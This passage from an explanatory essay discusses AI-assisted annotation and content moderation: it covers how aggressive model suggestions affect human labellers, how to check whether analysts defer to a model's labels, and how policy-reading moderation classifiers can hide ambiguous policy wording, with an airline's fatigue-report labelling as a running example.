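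In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) studied 78 professional annotators who were anonymising videos. Some used a program that made many suggestions, including wrong ones, and others used one that made only suggestions likely to be right. The annotators who got more suggestions missed less and finished sooner. It is probably easier to delete a wrong suggestion than to notice something the program missed. An airline that worries about missed fatigue could have its model propose the fatigue tag whenever there is some sign of it.

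The office should also have analysts label a random share of reports before they see the labels the model proposes. If they find fatigue much more often in those reports than in the others, they are deferring to the model. The office can then use the unassisted labels to test the model more fairly, as long as the analysts have evidence beyond the text.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

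Content moderators have begun to use classifiers that take the written policy as input along with each post. An ordinary classifier learns a definition of hate speech from labelled examples, so a platform that changes its definition has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier. With the newer kind, the platform can protect an additional group by editing a sentence of the policy.

OpenAI released such a classifier, with weights that anyone can download, in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). In one test, the classifier applied several policies to each case, and OpenAI counted a case as correct only if every decision matched the reference labels. The larger of the two versions got fewer than half of the cases right, slightly more than OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5. As with HFACS, this strict measure makes accuracy on each separate decision look worse than it is. OpenAI also acknowledged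 that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better on complex risks, and that reading and reasoning about a policy takes more time and computing power.

The main advantage of a written policy is that people can read it and argue about it. It is much easier to inspect than the program at St George's or an ordinary neural network.

But a policy rarely settles every case. When annotators disagreed about the Gab post that said traitors deserve to be shot, their disagreement showed that the definition of a protected group might be unclear. A classifier given the same definition will produce an answer, perhaps the same one every time, and the platform may never learn that the wording was ambiguous. The classifier's output then settles a policy question that nobody at the platform considered. Munir and colleagues also report that moderation results can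 be very sensitive to the format of a prompt. They worry that small changes to an instruction could now alter decisions on a large scale without any public accountability.

A platform can look for such ambiguities by writing the policy in two ways that its staff consider equivalent and having the model label the same posts under each. If a post's label changes, a person needs to decide the label, and the policy probably needs a clearer sentence. This won't catch an ambiguity that the model resolves the same way under both wordings, so staff should also label some borderline posts themselves before they see the model's answers.

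The airline can use the same flexibility to find out how much its fatigue figures depend on the definition. It could give a model the rosters and sleep histories and have it label the reports twice, once using Miller's two-part test and once using a stricter standard like Sumwalt's in the Colgan Air case. Human analysts would have to read 1,000 reports again to do this. If only a few labels changed, either definition would produce similar statistics, but if half the fatigue tags disappeared, the office would have to settle the definition before counting anything.
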